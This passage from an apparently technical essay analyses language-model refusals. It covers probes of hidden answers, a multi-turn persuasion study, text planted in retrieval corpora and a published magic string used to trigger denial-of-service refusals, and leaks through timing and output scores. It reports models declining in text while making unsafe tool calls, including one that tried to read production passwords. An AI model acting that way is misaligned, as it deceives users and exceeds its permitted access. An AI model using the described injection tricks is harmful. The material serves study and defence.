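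They would also ask which capital comes last, which changes the answer to Santiago but keeps the capitals the same. Half of the questions would use "first" and half "last", with the countries in either order, so that neither the wording nor the pair of capitals alone predicts whether the answer belongs to the first country named. A linear probe that could detect only those separate facts would do no better than chance.

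Let $S$ be a probe's accuracy on countries left out of its training. One probe reads a property of each capital, such as whether its name begins with a letter from A to M. Another reads which country supplies the answer. The two quantities of interest are

$$R = S_{\text{capital}}(\text{refused question}) - S_{\text{capital}}(\text{bare mention})$$

$$C = S_{\text{choice}}(\text{refused question}) - 0.5$$

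where the bare mention is a neutral sentence naming both countries. The claims then predict different results:

| What happens when the model refuses | $R$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| It has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it | About 0 | About 0 |
| It retrieves the capitals but doesn't choose | Above 0 | About 0 |
| It retrieves the capitals and chooses one | Above 0 | Above 0 |

If the capitals are already easy to read after the bare mention, $R$ could be near zero even though the capitals are available during the refusal. In that case the model retrieved them in response to the names rather than the question, but $C$ would still be informative.

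A high $C$ would show that the choice is present, but not that the model could have used it as an answer. To test that, the researchers could transplant a hidden state, as Liu, Wang and colleagues did, but take it from a refusing run. They would put it into a run about two other countries, with the refusal direction erased so that the model answers. If the model then outputs "Oslo", the refusing run contained the answer, or at least the means to produce it. Asking for the capital that comes last in the receiving run would help distinguish these two cases, because if that run's later layers made the choice, they would tend to pick Santiago.

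The earlier studies suggest several precautions. The training should include plenty of unrelated chat, or the capitals may leak into every hidden state. The researchers should test the probes on new countries, because Frank found that with 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers per state, a probe could fit even randomly shuffled labels perfectly. They should also repeat the measurements with a fixed neutral reply in place of the refusal, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) does with hidden-word models. If the choice is just as readable with the neutral reply, the model works it out whenever it reads such a question, regardless of its reply.

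## Whether refused text still affects what the model does

Refused text may still affect a model's later replies, regardless of how much the model had worked out when it refused. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to rank every funeral provider in the country by honesty, and to add that anyone who disagrees is a fool. The chatbot declines, and the user then asks which single provider it considers least honest. If the first request had no effect, the chatbot should be about as likely to answer as if something unobjectionable had come first.

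Jordan ran this kind of experiment in August 2026 on nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Social psychologists call the sequence "door in the face", because people who have just turned down a large request are more likely to grant a smaller one. The experiment used 60 pairs of requests. The smaller request in each pair asks for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions. The larger one asks for a ranking of the whole class, presented as objective fact, with an insult for anyone who disagrees. Each model received each smaller request ten times in each of four conditions:

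- on its own
- after a harmless factual question on the same topic
- after a larger request on an unrelated topic
- after the larger version of the same request

The model's own first reply stayed in the conversation. An answer counted as granting the smaller request only if two judge models from other companies both classified it that way. The table shows the percentage of smaller requests each model granted.

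| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated larger request | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 37.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
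| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

(The figures for unrelated requests come from a separate comparison, in which the direct and larger-version figures differ from these by about two points at most.)

Making the larger request first made four of the Claude models more likely to comply than asking directly did, with the largest increase in Opus 5. It made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely to comply, by 15.5 to 23 percentage points. The changes for the other two models could be due to chance. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger version mentioned a persuasion tactic, so there is no sign that recognizing one made the three models less likely to comply.

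### Which comparison isolates the refused text

Jordan asked whether the tactic works, and the right baseline for that is asking directly. To find out whether the refused text had an effect, we need to compare it with a neutral text in the same place, and the harmless question comes closest to that. This comparison changes the result for two of the models that became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro granted 1.7% of requests after the larger version and 0.7% after the harmless question, and GPT-5.6 Sol granted 43.3% and 41.0%. Most of their drop seems to come from having any earlier exchange on the topic rather than from having refused something. Opus 5 granted 65.8% and 10.8%, so its effect looks larger against this baseline than against asking directly.

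The unrelated request tests whether any refusal would have had the same effect. Both conditions used the same 60 larger requests, and the models declined the earlier requests about equally often, so the main difference is whether the earlier request matched the later one. All nine models granted more of the larger requests after a matching request than after an unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was statistically significant for seven. This is good evidence that the topic of the refused exchange affects what the model does next. On Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, an unrelated refused request also raised compliance, by 16.8 and 10.7 points. On five other models it lowered compliance, but Jordan had no condition with an unrelated harmless question, so the cause could be the change of subject rather than the refusal.

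The 65.8% for Opus 5 also includes many conversations in which it hadn't clearly refused. Both judges called its first reply a refusal only 57.5% of the time, and in some of the others it delivered the whole ranking of funeral providers, so it had little left to withhold. Opus 5 granted 42.3% of the smaller requests after a clean refusal and at least 97% after any other kind of first reply.

The 42.3% isn't a like-for-like comparison with the 29.3% for asking directly, because the larger requests that Opus 5 refused cleanly tend to belong to questions it was already less likely to answer. After accounting for this, Jordan still found a gain of 27 or 34 points, depending on how the questions are weighted. Choosing conversations by how the model behaved can bias the result, but the effect doesn't appear to depend on the failed refusals.

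### Refused requests from public benchmarks

Naming a dishonest funeral provider may be unfair, but people usually worry about more harmful requests. Jordan therefore repeated the experiment on six models, using requests from public refusal benchmarks that each model refused on some tries and answered on others.

The gain disappeared, with no model significantly more willing to comply after the larger request than when asked directly. Opus 5's compliance was 13.3 percentage points lower, but with only 30 requests, that difference could easily be chance. In conversations where the model had refused the larger request, compliance fell by 16 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28 on Gemini 3 Flash.

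Jordan attributes the difference to what the smaller request asks for. Requests in the first set ask only for an opinion, while most of the requests refused in the benchmark ask for something a person could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send. When Jordan had 265 of these requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. So the experiment provides no evidence that a refused request makes a model more likely to produce usable harmful content later.

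A refusal may make later attacks less likely to succeed. Jordan cites a 2025 study in which attacks over several turns succeeded 54.7% of the time, but only 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. But this comparison is observational, and conversations that begin with a refusal probably contain more blatant requests. Another study that Jordan cites added invented examples of refusals to the prompt and found that attacks then succeeded less often. That is better evidence that the refusals themselves, rather than the refused text, cause the drop.

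### Separating the refused text from the refusal

In Jordan's conversations, the refused request always appears with the model's reply, so either could affect what happens next. Jordan's explanation, that a model tends to stay consistent with what it has just said, favours the reply. A model that declined to state a ranking as fact can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, but a model that declined to write a script would contradict itself by writing a shorter one. The replies also differ between models in ways that might matter. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its first replies with an offer to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5.

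Deleting the whole exchange wouldn't tell the two apart. A model that keeps no memory between calls sees only the text it receives, so a conversation without the exchange is the same as asking directly. A useful test has to delete one half at a time, and put something neutral in its place so that the number of turns stays the same. That gives four versions of the conversation. Let $p_{11}$ be the rate at which the model grants the smaller request when both the larger request and the refusal remain, $p_{10}$ the rate when only the request remains, $p_{01}$ the rate when only the refusal remains, and $p_{00}$ the rate when neither does. The average effects of the refused text and of the refusal are

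$$E_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{11}-p_{01})+(p_{10}-p_{00})\right]$$

$$E_{\text{refusal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{11}-p_{10})+(p_{01}-p_{00})\right]$$

Suppose the results were these (the numbers are invented):

| | Refusal kept | Neutral reply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Larger request kept | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Neutral message instead | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Then $E_{\text{text}}$ would be 0.05 and $E_{\text{refusal}}$ would be 0.25, so most of the influence would come from the model's own words. If the top-left figure were 0.60 and the other three were all 0.30, both averages would be 0.15, even though neither the text nor the refusal would have any effect without the other. The tester should therefore look at all four figures, not only the averages.

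A natural refusal often restates the request, so a tester who deletes the request but keeps the refusal leaves much of the text in place. A fixed reply such as "I can't help with that" avoids this, but it also removes the offers that Opus 5 tends to make, so it would be worth testing both kinds of reply. Refusing a harmless question also makes the conversation strange, which might itself change the model's behaviour.

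The tester must also rerun the model from scratch on each edited conversation. Removing only the refused message's entries from the KV cache isn't enough, because the model computed the entries for later words while attending to that message.

The confound matters less to someone building an application, because removing both the request and the refusal removes whatever influence either had, provided that no cache, summary or memory feature has kept a copy. If the user's later messages refer back to the exchange, the model will have less context for interpreting them.

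### Refusing in chat and acting through a tool

An agent can decline a request in words and still carry it out through a tool. If the email assistant tells the woman it won't forward her invoice but has already made the tool call that forwards it, the refusal doesn't help her.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request has three matched versions: a plain chat message, one for a model with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. The tools can take actions such as placing a trade or retrieving a patient's record. Fixed rules mark a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asks for protected data or leaves out a required approval.

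Their main measure is conditioned divergence. Let $\mathcal{T}_R$ be the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat. For tool version $m$, the conditioned divergence is

$$\Delta_m^{\text{cond}} = \frac{\left|\{t \in \mathcal{T}_R : \text{unsafe}_m(t)\}\right|}{\left|\mathcal{T}_R\right|}$$

which is the share of those requests on which the same model made an unsafe call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat and made unsafe calls on about 150 of the matching tool prompts, so its divergence was 0.52. The table gives percentages for all five models without the added pressure.

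| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

A refusal in chat still helps predict whether a model will make an unsafe tool call. These figures imply that Llama made unsafe calls on about 48% of the requests it had not refused, twice the rate for those it had. Qwen's refusals were much less predictive, with rates of about 62% for requests it had not refused and 52% for those it had. Command R's low divergence is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

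Conditioned divergence pairs a refusal in a chat run with a tool call in a separate run, so it doesn't show any model refusing and acting in the same reply. It would be just as high for a model that always matched its words to its actions but was more permissive when it had tools. Each prompt also ran only once per model, so some of the divergence may be ordinary variation between runs. The prompts also differ in wording, since the tool prompts name specific tools and the chat prompts don't mention any.

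Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, dealt with the wording by keeping each harmful request the same and changing only the instructions and tools around it. A system prompt describing the model as an agent made little consistent difference. Showing the model the relevant tools lowered refusals on all eight of their open models, even when they told it to answer in prose. Telling it to act lowered them further. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in plain chat, 40% when it could see the tools and 10% when told to use them. The total drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 points. (A judge model scored the plain chat replies while a program looked for tool calls in the rest, so part of the drop could reflect the scoring.)

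The drop in refusals when models use tools doesn't seem to come from a failure to detect harm. A harmfulness direction computed from chat prompts separated harmful from harmless tool prompts with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But at the same harmfulness score, a model was more likely to refuse in chat than with tools. Similarly, a model can detect an injected instruction and fail to resist it.

### Restoring the refusal signal

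Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause of the divergence in the refusal direction. In four of their five models, hidden states had a smaller component along this direction when the model had tools. In all five, a smaller component predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, they restored it. For a direction $v$ of length one, they replaced the tool run's hidden state at one layer with

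$$r'_{\text{tool}} = r_{\text{tool}} + \left(v^{\top} r_{\text{chat}} - v^{\top} r_{\text{tool}}\right) v$$

which gives it the same component along $v$ as the matching chat prompt and leaves the rest alone.

The change prevented 13% of the unsafe calls on Llama, 20% on Mistral, 24% on Qwen, 34% on Command R and 90% on Gemma, although Command R and Gemma had only about 40 unsafe calls each to begin with. Since many unsafe calls remained, the weaker signal is not the whole explanation. The signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than whether the call is safe, because in most of the prevented cases the model made no call at all rather than a safe one, and 80–96% of the remaining calls were still unsafe.

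Erasing a true refusal direction should make a model refuse less, but erasing the direction used here raised refusals of harmful chat requests from 78% to 94% on Qwen and from 66% to 100% on Gemma. For these two models at least, the patching result may be better evidence that the direction was poorly chosen than of why refusals fail to carry over.

### Declining and acting in the same run

The most recent evidence from a single run dates from February 2026. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six commercial and open models tools that returned invented sensitive data, then asked for things the models shouldn't look up or do. They counted the runs in which the model attempted a forbidden tool call but its final text refused the request and revealed no personal information.

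Every model sometimes refused in its text but called a tool anyway. This happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs even when the system prompt told the models to explain why they couldn't comply instead of calling a tool. Under that prompt, the share of text refusals accompanied by a tool call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, it was 7.2% for Claude and 79.3% (211 of 266) for GPT-5.2.

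However, many of these cases may not involve a contradiction. The scoring used the text that the model wrote after all its tool calls had finished. It would therefore count a model that looked up a patient's record and then declined to pass it on, as well as one that announced a refusal and looked up the record anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, but add that 167 of the 219 cases involved a single forbidden call, which they think is hard to explain as exploration. But one would also expect a single call followed by a refusal from a model that looked first and decided afterwards.

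In a third of the runs, a separate program blocked forbidden calls and told the model so. If the model then wrote "I cannot access these records", it might have been reporting the block, but the text could still count as a refusal.

The clearest cases are those where the tool call itself exposes the data. In some GPT-5.2 runs, the reply contained the placeholder "[REDACTED]" while the call's arguments contained the real social security numbers, birth dates or passwords. The reply and the call contradict each other whichever came first. Cartagena and Teixeira also quote a run in which Claude identified a request as a jailbreak in its reasoning and decided not to go along with it. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if necessary, and the controls did block the attempt.

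So a model can decline in words and act in the same run, and checking whether the email assistant resisted an attack therefore requires looking at its log of tool calls as well as its reply. How often models act while declining is uncertain, and all six models now have successors. The requests in all three studies came from the user. None of the studies tested an instruction planted in a document, which Gupta and colleagues list as future work.

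### When a refusal is what the attacker wants

Retrieval-augmented generation systems are the most exposed to attackers who want to cause a refusal. These systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the results to a model. A company might use one to answer staff questions from its internal files. Anyone who can add a document to the collection may be able to affect the answers.

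*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single planted document could make a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system refuse a particular question, but left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) partly answered that with a planted text that made models refuse several different questions. The text triggered the models' own safety training, so they refused to answer legitimate questions when objectionable material appeared alongside them.

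An attacker can plant text that tells the model to refuse, and if the model refuses, it has followed the attacker's instruction. Text that only looks dangerous can produce the same refusal, because the developer trained the model to refuse such text. A security test that counts every refusal as a successful defence would record both attacks as failures.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies attacks that make a system reply without openly refusing or answering the question, for instance by dwelling on how uncertain or disputed the subject is. The user may take this for proper caution, and an operator who counts refusals won't see an increase.

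Some agents are much more likely than others to decline a question after their search tool reports that it can't supply an answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this with questions that had no answer in the documents, so the agents should have declined. On average, the tool's message raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined from 24.4% to 83.7%. The rate for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, two of Anthropic's newest models, rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. Responding so little to the message is a fault when the message is true, but it might protect these models from a planted message that is false. This is only a guess, because the study didn't test an attack and a model may treat a notice from its search tool differently from a sentence in a document.

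At least one piece of text planted to trigger a refusal has worked outside the laboratory. Anthropic had published a string of characters that always triggered a refusal from Claude, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. In *Blocking Claude*, aphyr reported that people could put the string in web pages and files, and that Claude would end conversations in which it read them. Olejnik pointed out that the string could also hide content from a company that used Claude to review documents automatically, because a document containing it could end the review before any checks ran. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists malware among the places where the string has turned up, and notes that as of May 2026 Anthropic has patched the behaviour, so the string no longer works.

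While the magic string still worked, it affected requests after the one first refused. zabuqasem, in *[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*, summarises Frichette's article and says that later requests kept failing until someone removed the string or reset the session. Removing the string was in effect a deletion test, and it ended the failures. But the refusals came from Anthropic's classifiers, which reacted to the same text each time the application sent it, so the repeated failures don't show that the first refusal changed anything in Claude.

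Ordinary false alarms could have a similar effect without any special string. In Jordan's screening, a classifier stopped Opus 5 on 517 of 5,914 prompts that benchmarks label as harmless. Those prompts were written to look unsafe, so the rate for everyday email should be far lower, but an attacker can write an email to look unsafe too.

Anthropic's sample code for handling these refusals resets the conversation. For the woman with the email assistant, that would clear both the planted text and her request. If she then asked for the summary again, the assistant would open the same inbox and could refuse again unless the malicious email had been removed or skipped.

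## What can be inferred from the fact that a model refused

When a planted text makes a model refuse, the user doesn't get her answer, and someone else may learn something from the refusal. Even a blandly worded refusal can reveal information, because whether the model refuses depends on its input.

A caller might ask a clinic's AI assistant, which can read the patient files, whether his neighbour is a patient, and the assistant might decline. If it declines more often when the neighbour has a file, the caller has learned something about a secret in the model's context. Somebody else may be able to tell that the assistant has refused a user without seeing the conversation, and so learn something about what the user asked. Anyone who sends the assistant hundreds of questions to see which ones it declines is learning the clinic's rules. These are all examples of leakage, a change in what an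 observer can infer about a secret after seeing the system's behaviour. They need different remedies, and protecting the files can reveal the clinic's rules.

### A refusal that gives away a salary

Database researchers studied refusals that leak secrets long before chatbots existed. A company might let its analysts ask for the total or maximum salary in a group of employees while keeping each person's salary private. A program called an auditor checks every question and refuses it if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal someone's salary.

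Suppose an analyst knows that the largest of three salaries is £90,000. She now asks for the larger of the first two.

| The three salaries | Larger of the first two | What the answer would reveal | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 6 | 9 | One of the first two people earns 9 | Answers |
| 4, 9, 6 | 9 | One of the first two people earns 9 | Answers |
| 5, 4, 9 | 5 | The third person earns 9 | Declines |

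When one of the first two people earns 9, the auditor can safely answer, because the analyst can't tell which of them it is. It declines only when both earn less. The analyst can therefore infer from a refusal that the third person earns 9, which the auditor was supposed to hide.

A refusal can expose several people at once. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim in which three values add up to 15 and the auditor declines to give their maximum. The maximum would expose somebody only if all three values were 5, so the refusal reveals all three. In another of Nissim's examples, the values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor is meant to stop anyone from learning a value to within about 1. It declines to give the sum of the first two, which means that both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. It then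 reveals that the second and third add up to 50. This rules out the high range, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. The leak happened partly because the auditor considered only its previous answers when it judged the later question, and did not account for what its refusal had revealed.

### Deciding without looking at the answer

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a remedy, and later published a longer version under the title *Denials leak information* (2013). The auditor in the salary example looks up the true answer before it decides whether to give it. A simulatable auditor decides from the questions so far and the answers it has already given:

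$$\text{decision}_{i+1} = f(q_1,\dots,q_{i+1};\; a_1,\dots,a_i)$$

The formula uses the new question $q_{i+1}$ but not its answer $a_{i+1}$. The analyst also has everything on the right-hand side, so she could run the same calculation and predict the refusal before asking. Since she could do this without access to the salaries, she learns nothing new about them from the refusal.

A simulatable auditor can consider every set of salaries that fits the earlier answers and decline if any of them would make the new answer unsafe. If the earlier answer was a maximum of 9, the salaries could be 5, 4 and 9, so the auditor declines to give the larger of the first two whatever the real salaries are. This protects the third person, but it also denies the analyst a harmless answer when the salaries are 9, 4 and 6. If each person is equally likely to be the top earner and nobody ties, the simulatable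 auditor declines every time, while the first auditor declines one time in three.

The same idea works when knowledge of the secret is a matter of degree. The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* begin with a rule that rejects a question if the answer would lead the attacker to give the actual secret a probability above 0.15. Such a rejection can reveal information, so the slides instead apply the limit to every possible value of the secret.

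*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) gives a medical example of how a refusal can leak information. In its simplified model, a patient has a 5% chance of cancer, plus 15 percentage points for each parent who has it and 25 for regular smoking. Carl smokes, and suppose a researcher already knows that his mother has cancer, so she puts his chance of cancer at 45%. The policy requires her estimate to stay below 50%. She now asks about his father, who has agreed to share his diagnosis with her. A "yes" would raise her estimate to 60%. If the system refuses only when the true answer is "yes", she can infer from the refusal that the father has cancer, and her estimate rises to 60% anyway. Guarnieri and colleagues therefore treat a refusal as a possible leak when they calculate what a user can believe.

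Other researchers still let refusals depend on the data but try to account for what they reveal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* works out everything each refusal reveals and uses it to judge later questions. That would catch the second question in the interval example, but it would be too late in the example where all three values are 5, because the first refusal has already revealed everyone's value. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* aims for a stronger standard, full deniability, under which the person asking should learn nothing about the sensitive data.

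A language model can't easily be a simulatable auditor by itself. If the clinic's files are in its context, they can influence its whole reply, including whether it refuses. The developer can prevent the files from influencing refusals by having a separate component decide when to refuse, such as an input filter that reads only the caller's question. A filter that blocks the model's drafts when they name a patient has the same flaw as the first auditor, because it blocks a reply only when there is something to hide.

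### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Governments use a similar remedy. In the 1970s, a journalist asked the CIA for records connected with the Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any, and American lawyers still call this a Glomar response. It protects the secret only if the agency also gives it when it has no records. Otherwise, requesters can infer from the response that records exist.

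Shmatikov's slides compare the auditor's refusals with those of witnesses such as Oliver North, who declined on constitutional grounds to answer questions about the Iran-Contra affair. In an American criminal trial, the judge can tell jurors not to hold a defendant's silence against him. This forbids jurors to use the information in the silence but does not remove it, so the same approach would not stop a caller who wants to know about his neighbour.

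### How much one refusal reveals

Few models refuse as predictably as a database auditor, so their refusals usually shift an observer's beliefs without settling the matter. Suppose the caller thinks it equally likely that the clinic has a record for his neighbour and that it doesn't. The assistant refuses 95% of the time if the record exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't (these figures are invented). After a refusal, the probability of a record is

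$$P(\text{record} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 0.5} \approx 0.905$$

If the assistant doesn't refuse, the probability falls to about 0.053, even if the caller ignores what the reply says. When an assistant usually refuses if there is something to hide, a reply that isn't a refusal is evidence that there is nothing to hide.

One can state the size of the leak in bits. An observer who gives something a probability $p$ has an uncertainty of

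$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at one half and 0 when he is certain. The caller begins with 1 bit of uncertainty. He has about 0.454 bits left after a refusal, which happens 52.5% of the time, and about 0.297 after any other reply. On average, then, one reply tells him

$$1 - (0.525 \times 0.454 + 0.475 \times 0.297) \approx 0.62 \text{ bits}$$

If the assistant refused equally often in both cases, whether 10% or 95% of the time, the fraction would again be one half and the reply would carry 0 bits. This is noninterference applied to the patient's file.

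The 0.905 depends heavily on what the caller believed beforehand. If he had picked a name at random and thought there was a 1% chance of a record, the same refusal would raise the probability only to about 9%. So a single refusal is poor grounds for concluding that a record exists, unless the caller already had some reason to suspect it.

Repeated questions can make up for this. If each reply is an independent draw and the caller starts at a probability of one half, two refusals in a row raise it to 0.989. Some security designs have less need to guard against this. In *True2F*, Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2019) design a login token that should be safe even if its manufacturer is malicious. They leave deliberate failures out of their main guarantee because failing at a chosen moment gives a token at most a negligible advantage in smuggling out keys. A user who sees the failure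 can also throw the token away, whereas the clinic's caller can ring again after a refusal.

An average in bits can also hide a rare but severe leak. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) instead measures how much an observation multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing a secret, in the worst case over everything the attacker might want to guess. The caller's chance of guessing right rises from 50% to 92.5%, a factor of 1.85, or about 0.89 bits on this scale.

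They illustrate the difference with an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. One system reveals an entire 80-bit password one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, while another always reveals 11 of the 80 bits. By the usual average, the first leaks slightly less, about 10.2 bits. But an attacker has at least a one-in-eight chance of getting the password from the first system and practically no chance from the second. Refusals like the one that exposed three values of 5 follow the first pattern, since they are rare but reveal everything when they occur.

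### What refusals reveal about the rules

To learn the rules, a tester can vary the question and see where the refusals begin. Suppose a shop's assistant declines refunds above a secret limit, which is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,024. If the tester asks about the middle of the remaining range each time, ten replies are enough to find the exact limit, since each one halves the possibilities and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

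Rules about subjects are harder to find than rules about amounts, but comparing responses to matched requests can expose them. Liu, Yu and colleagues needed such a comparison, not just a single refusal, to find that Chinese-developed models refuse political requests far more often when the requests concern China.

A tester can also infer the wrong rule about what a model refuses. Models sometimes give different replies to the same prompt, and a provider may run extra checks on an account that has recently sent risky-looking requests. If a tester sends hundreds of such requests, some of the refusals may therefore result from the account's history rather than the text being tested.

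Whether this leak matters depends on the rule. A user is better off knowing what an assistant won't do, and developers publish many of their policies. A secret refund limit is different, because a customer who knows it can ask for one pound less. Simulatable auditing protects the salaries because the analyst can predict each refusal, which requires her to know how the auditor decides. Likewise, the clinic could announce that it never says who its patients are, and this wouldn't weaken the protection.

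### What an eavesdropper can tell from the time a reply takes

A refusal is often a sentence or two, while an answer can run to several paragraphs, so anyone who can tell how long a model spends generating a reply may be able to guess whether it refused. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, tested this on servers where different customers rent separate graphics processors (GPUs) but share the machine's main memory. The eavesdropper was another customer with no access to the model or the conversation. It could measure only how long its own memory reads took, and these slowed very slightly while the model was generating text.

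Song and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on answers, for which guessing gives 0.5. They started each model afresh for every run:

| Model | Runs | Could the eavesdropper detect refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | Yes, with a balanced accuracy of 0.955 on 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3 | On two runs, at 0.65 and 0.82; the third failed |
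| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | No better than guessing on one run; the other two failed |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | No, because refusals and answers took about equally long |

The failed runs, including two of the three on Llama, are those in which the eavesdropper couldn't reliably tell where one reply ended and the next began. In the third Llama run, the eavesdropper could separate the replies but still did no better than guessing, even though Llama's answers took 90 to 120 seconds longer than its refusals.

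Mistral's result is no reason to prefer it, because the model refused only 2 of 22 prompts and answered prohibited requests at full length, which left hardly anything to detect. The better a model's refusals track harm, the more an eavesdropper can learn about the request from each one. In the disguised spelling that Zhang and colleagues tested, Llama refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, so an eavesdropper would learn nothing from its refusals about which kind the user had sent. With Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rates of 91% for harmful requests and 30% for harmless ones, each reply would reveal about 0.31 bits if both kinds were equally common.

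The attack also worked only under fairly narrow conditions. The model had to keep part of itself in the server's main memory, requests had to arrive a couple of seconds apart, and the memory had to be busy. The eavesdropper could make the memory busy with some effort. When Song and colleagues tried a standard production setup, vLLM with a cache extension, they couldn't even tell when the model was active. Their AUROC was between 0.495 and 0.497 in all four configurations.

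Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms on ordinary traffic. If a model refuses 2% of requests, and the detector is right 95.5% of the time about both refusals and answers, only about 30% of the replies it flags will be refusals. The real figure is probably lower, because some ordinary questions have one-line answers, which take about as long as a short refusal. The eavesdropper would still not know what the user had asked for, or whether the model had refused something harmless.

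### Scores left beside a refusal

A typed decision model chooses one option from a fixed list and typically also returns a score for every option. In *TUPLE-Bench*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores reveal a secret that the chosen option does not. In one of their invented settings, a dispatcher is allowed to know that a parcel is late but not why. The model reads an internal report and chooses one of 16 possible causes or a seventeenth option, "withhold". It is instructed to choose "withhold" if the dispatcher has no permission to know the cause, which was true in every case.

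Suppose the model gives "withhold" a score of 0.90, "sorting backlog" 0.07, "missed transfer" 0.01, and the other 14 causes a combined 0.02. It has correctly chosen "withhold", but anyone who sees the scores can learn the cause from the second-highest one.

Yang and colleagues did this for nine models on 1,440 cases each. OpenJev never withheld the cause, and chose the correct one in about 97% of cases. For the other eight models, the highest remaining score identified the cause in 87.53% to 99.91% of the cases where they had withheld it, against 6.25% for a random guess. Following the instruction more reliably didn't hide the cause, since Sage withheld it in 98.96% of cases and its highest remaining score still identified it in 98.25% of those.

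Secrets leak easily in this test because they are among the options the model has to score. Yang and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which the model could choose only between broad categories that the dispatcher was allowed to know, such as "delay" and "damage". An attacker who knew the correct category and two possible causes then tried to pick the right cause. Seeing only the category the model chose, he was right 51% to 58% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With all the scores, he was right 63% to 75% of the time. The leak is much smaller in this version, but it still occurs even though no score refers to the cause.

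Liu, Wang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to refuse two-option questions. Someone who saw only the model's scores for the two answer letters could not have worked out the answer, although a probe could. The cases are synthetic, and the result may not carry over to chatbots, which usually show users no scores.

When a model has withheld, the obvious fix is to return the label without the scores. The dispatcher should lose little, because she has no right to information about the causes. Scores for the permitted categories are harder to give up, because they let her send doubtful cases for review. On all nine models, they lowered the average loss from her decisions in each of three tasks, by between 10% and 76%. When she chose without them, six models stayed within the loss tolerance that Yang and colleagues had set in advance on one task, and none did on the other two.

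As a compromise, they propose replacing the scores with standard ones that lead to the same decisions. On the three models they tested, this cut the attacker's success rate from 69% to 59%, from 62% to 51% and from 76% to 52%, without changing the decisions for any of the 18 combinations of task and cost they had specified. It guarantees nothing for other uses, and the decisions themselves can still reveal something about the cause.

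### The price of uninformative refusals

The clinic's assistant could hide who has a record by refusing just as often when there is no record. The table keeps the assistant's refusal rate at 95% when a record exists and raises the rate when none exists, again for a caller who initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a record.

| Refusal rate when no record exists | Probability of a record after a refusal | Average bits per reply |
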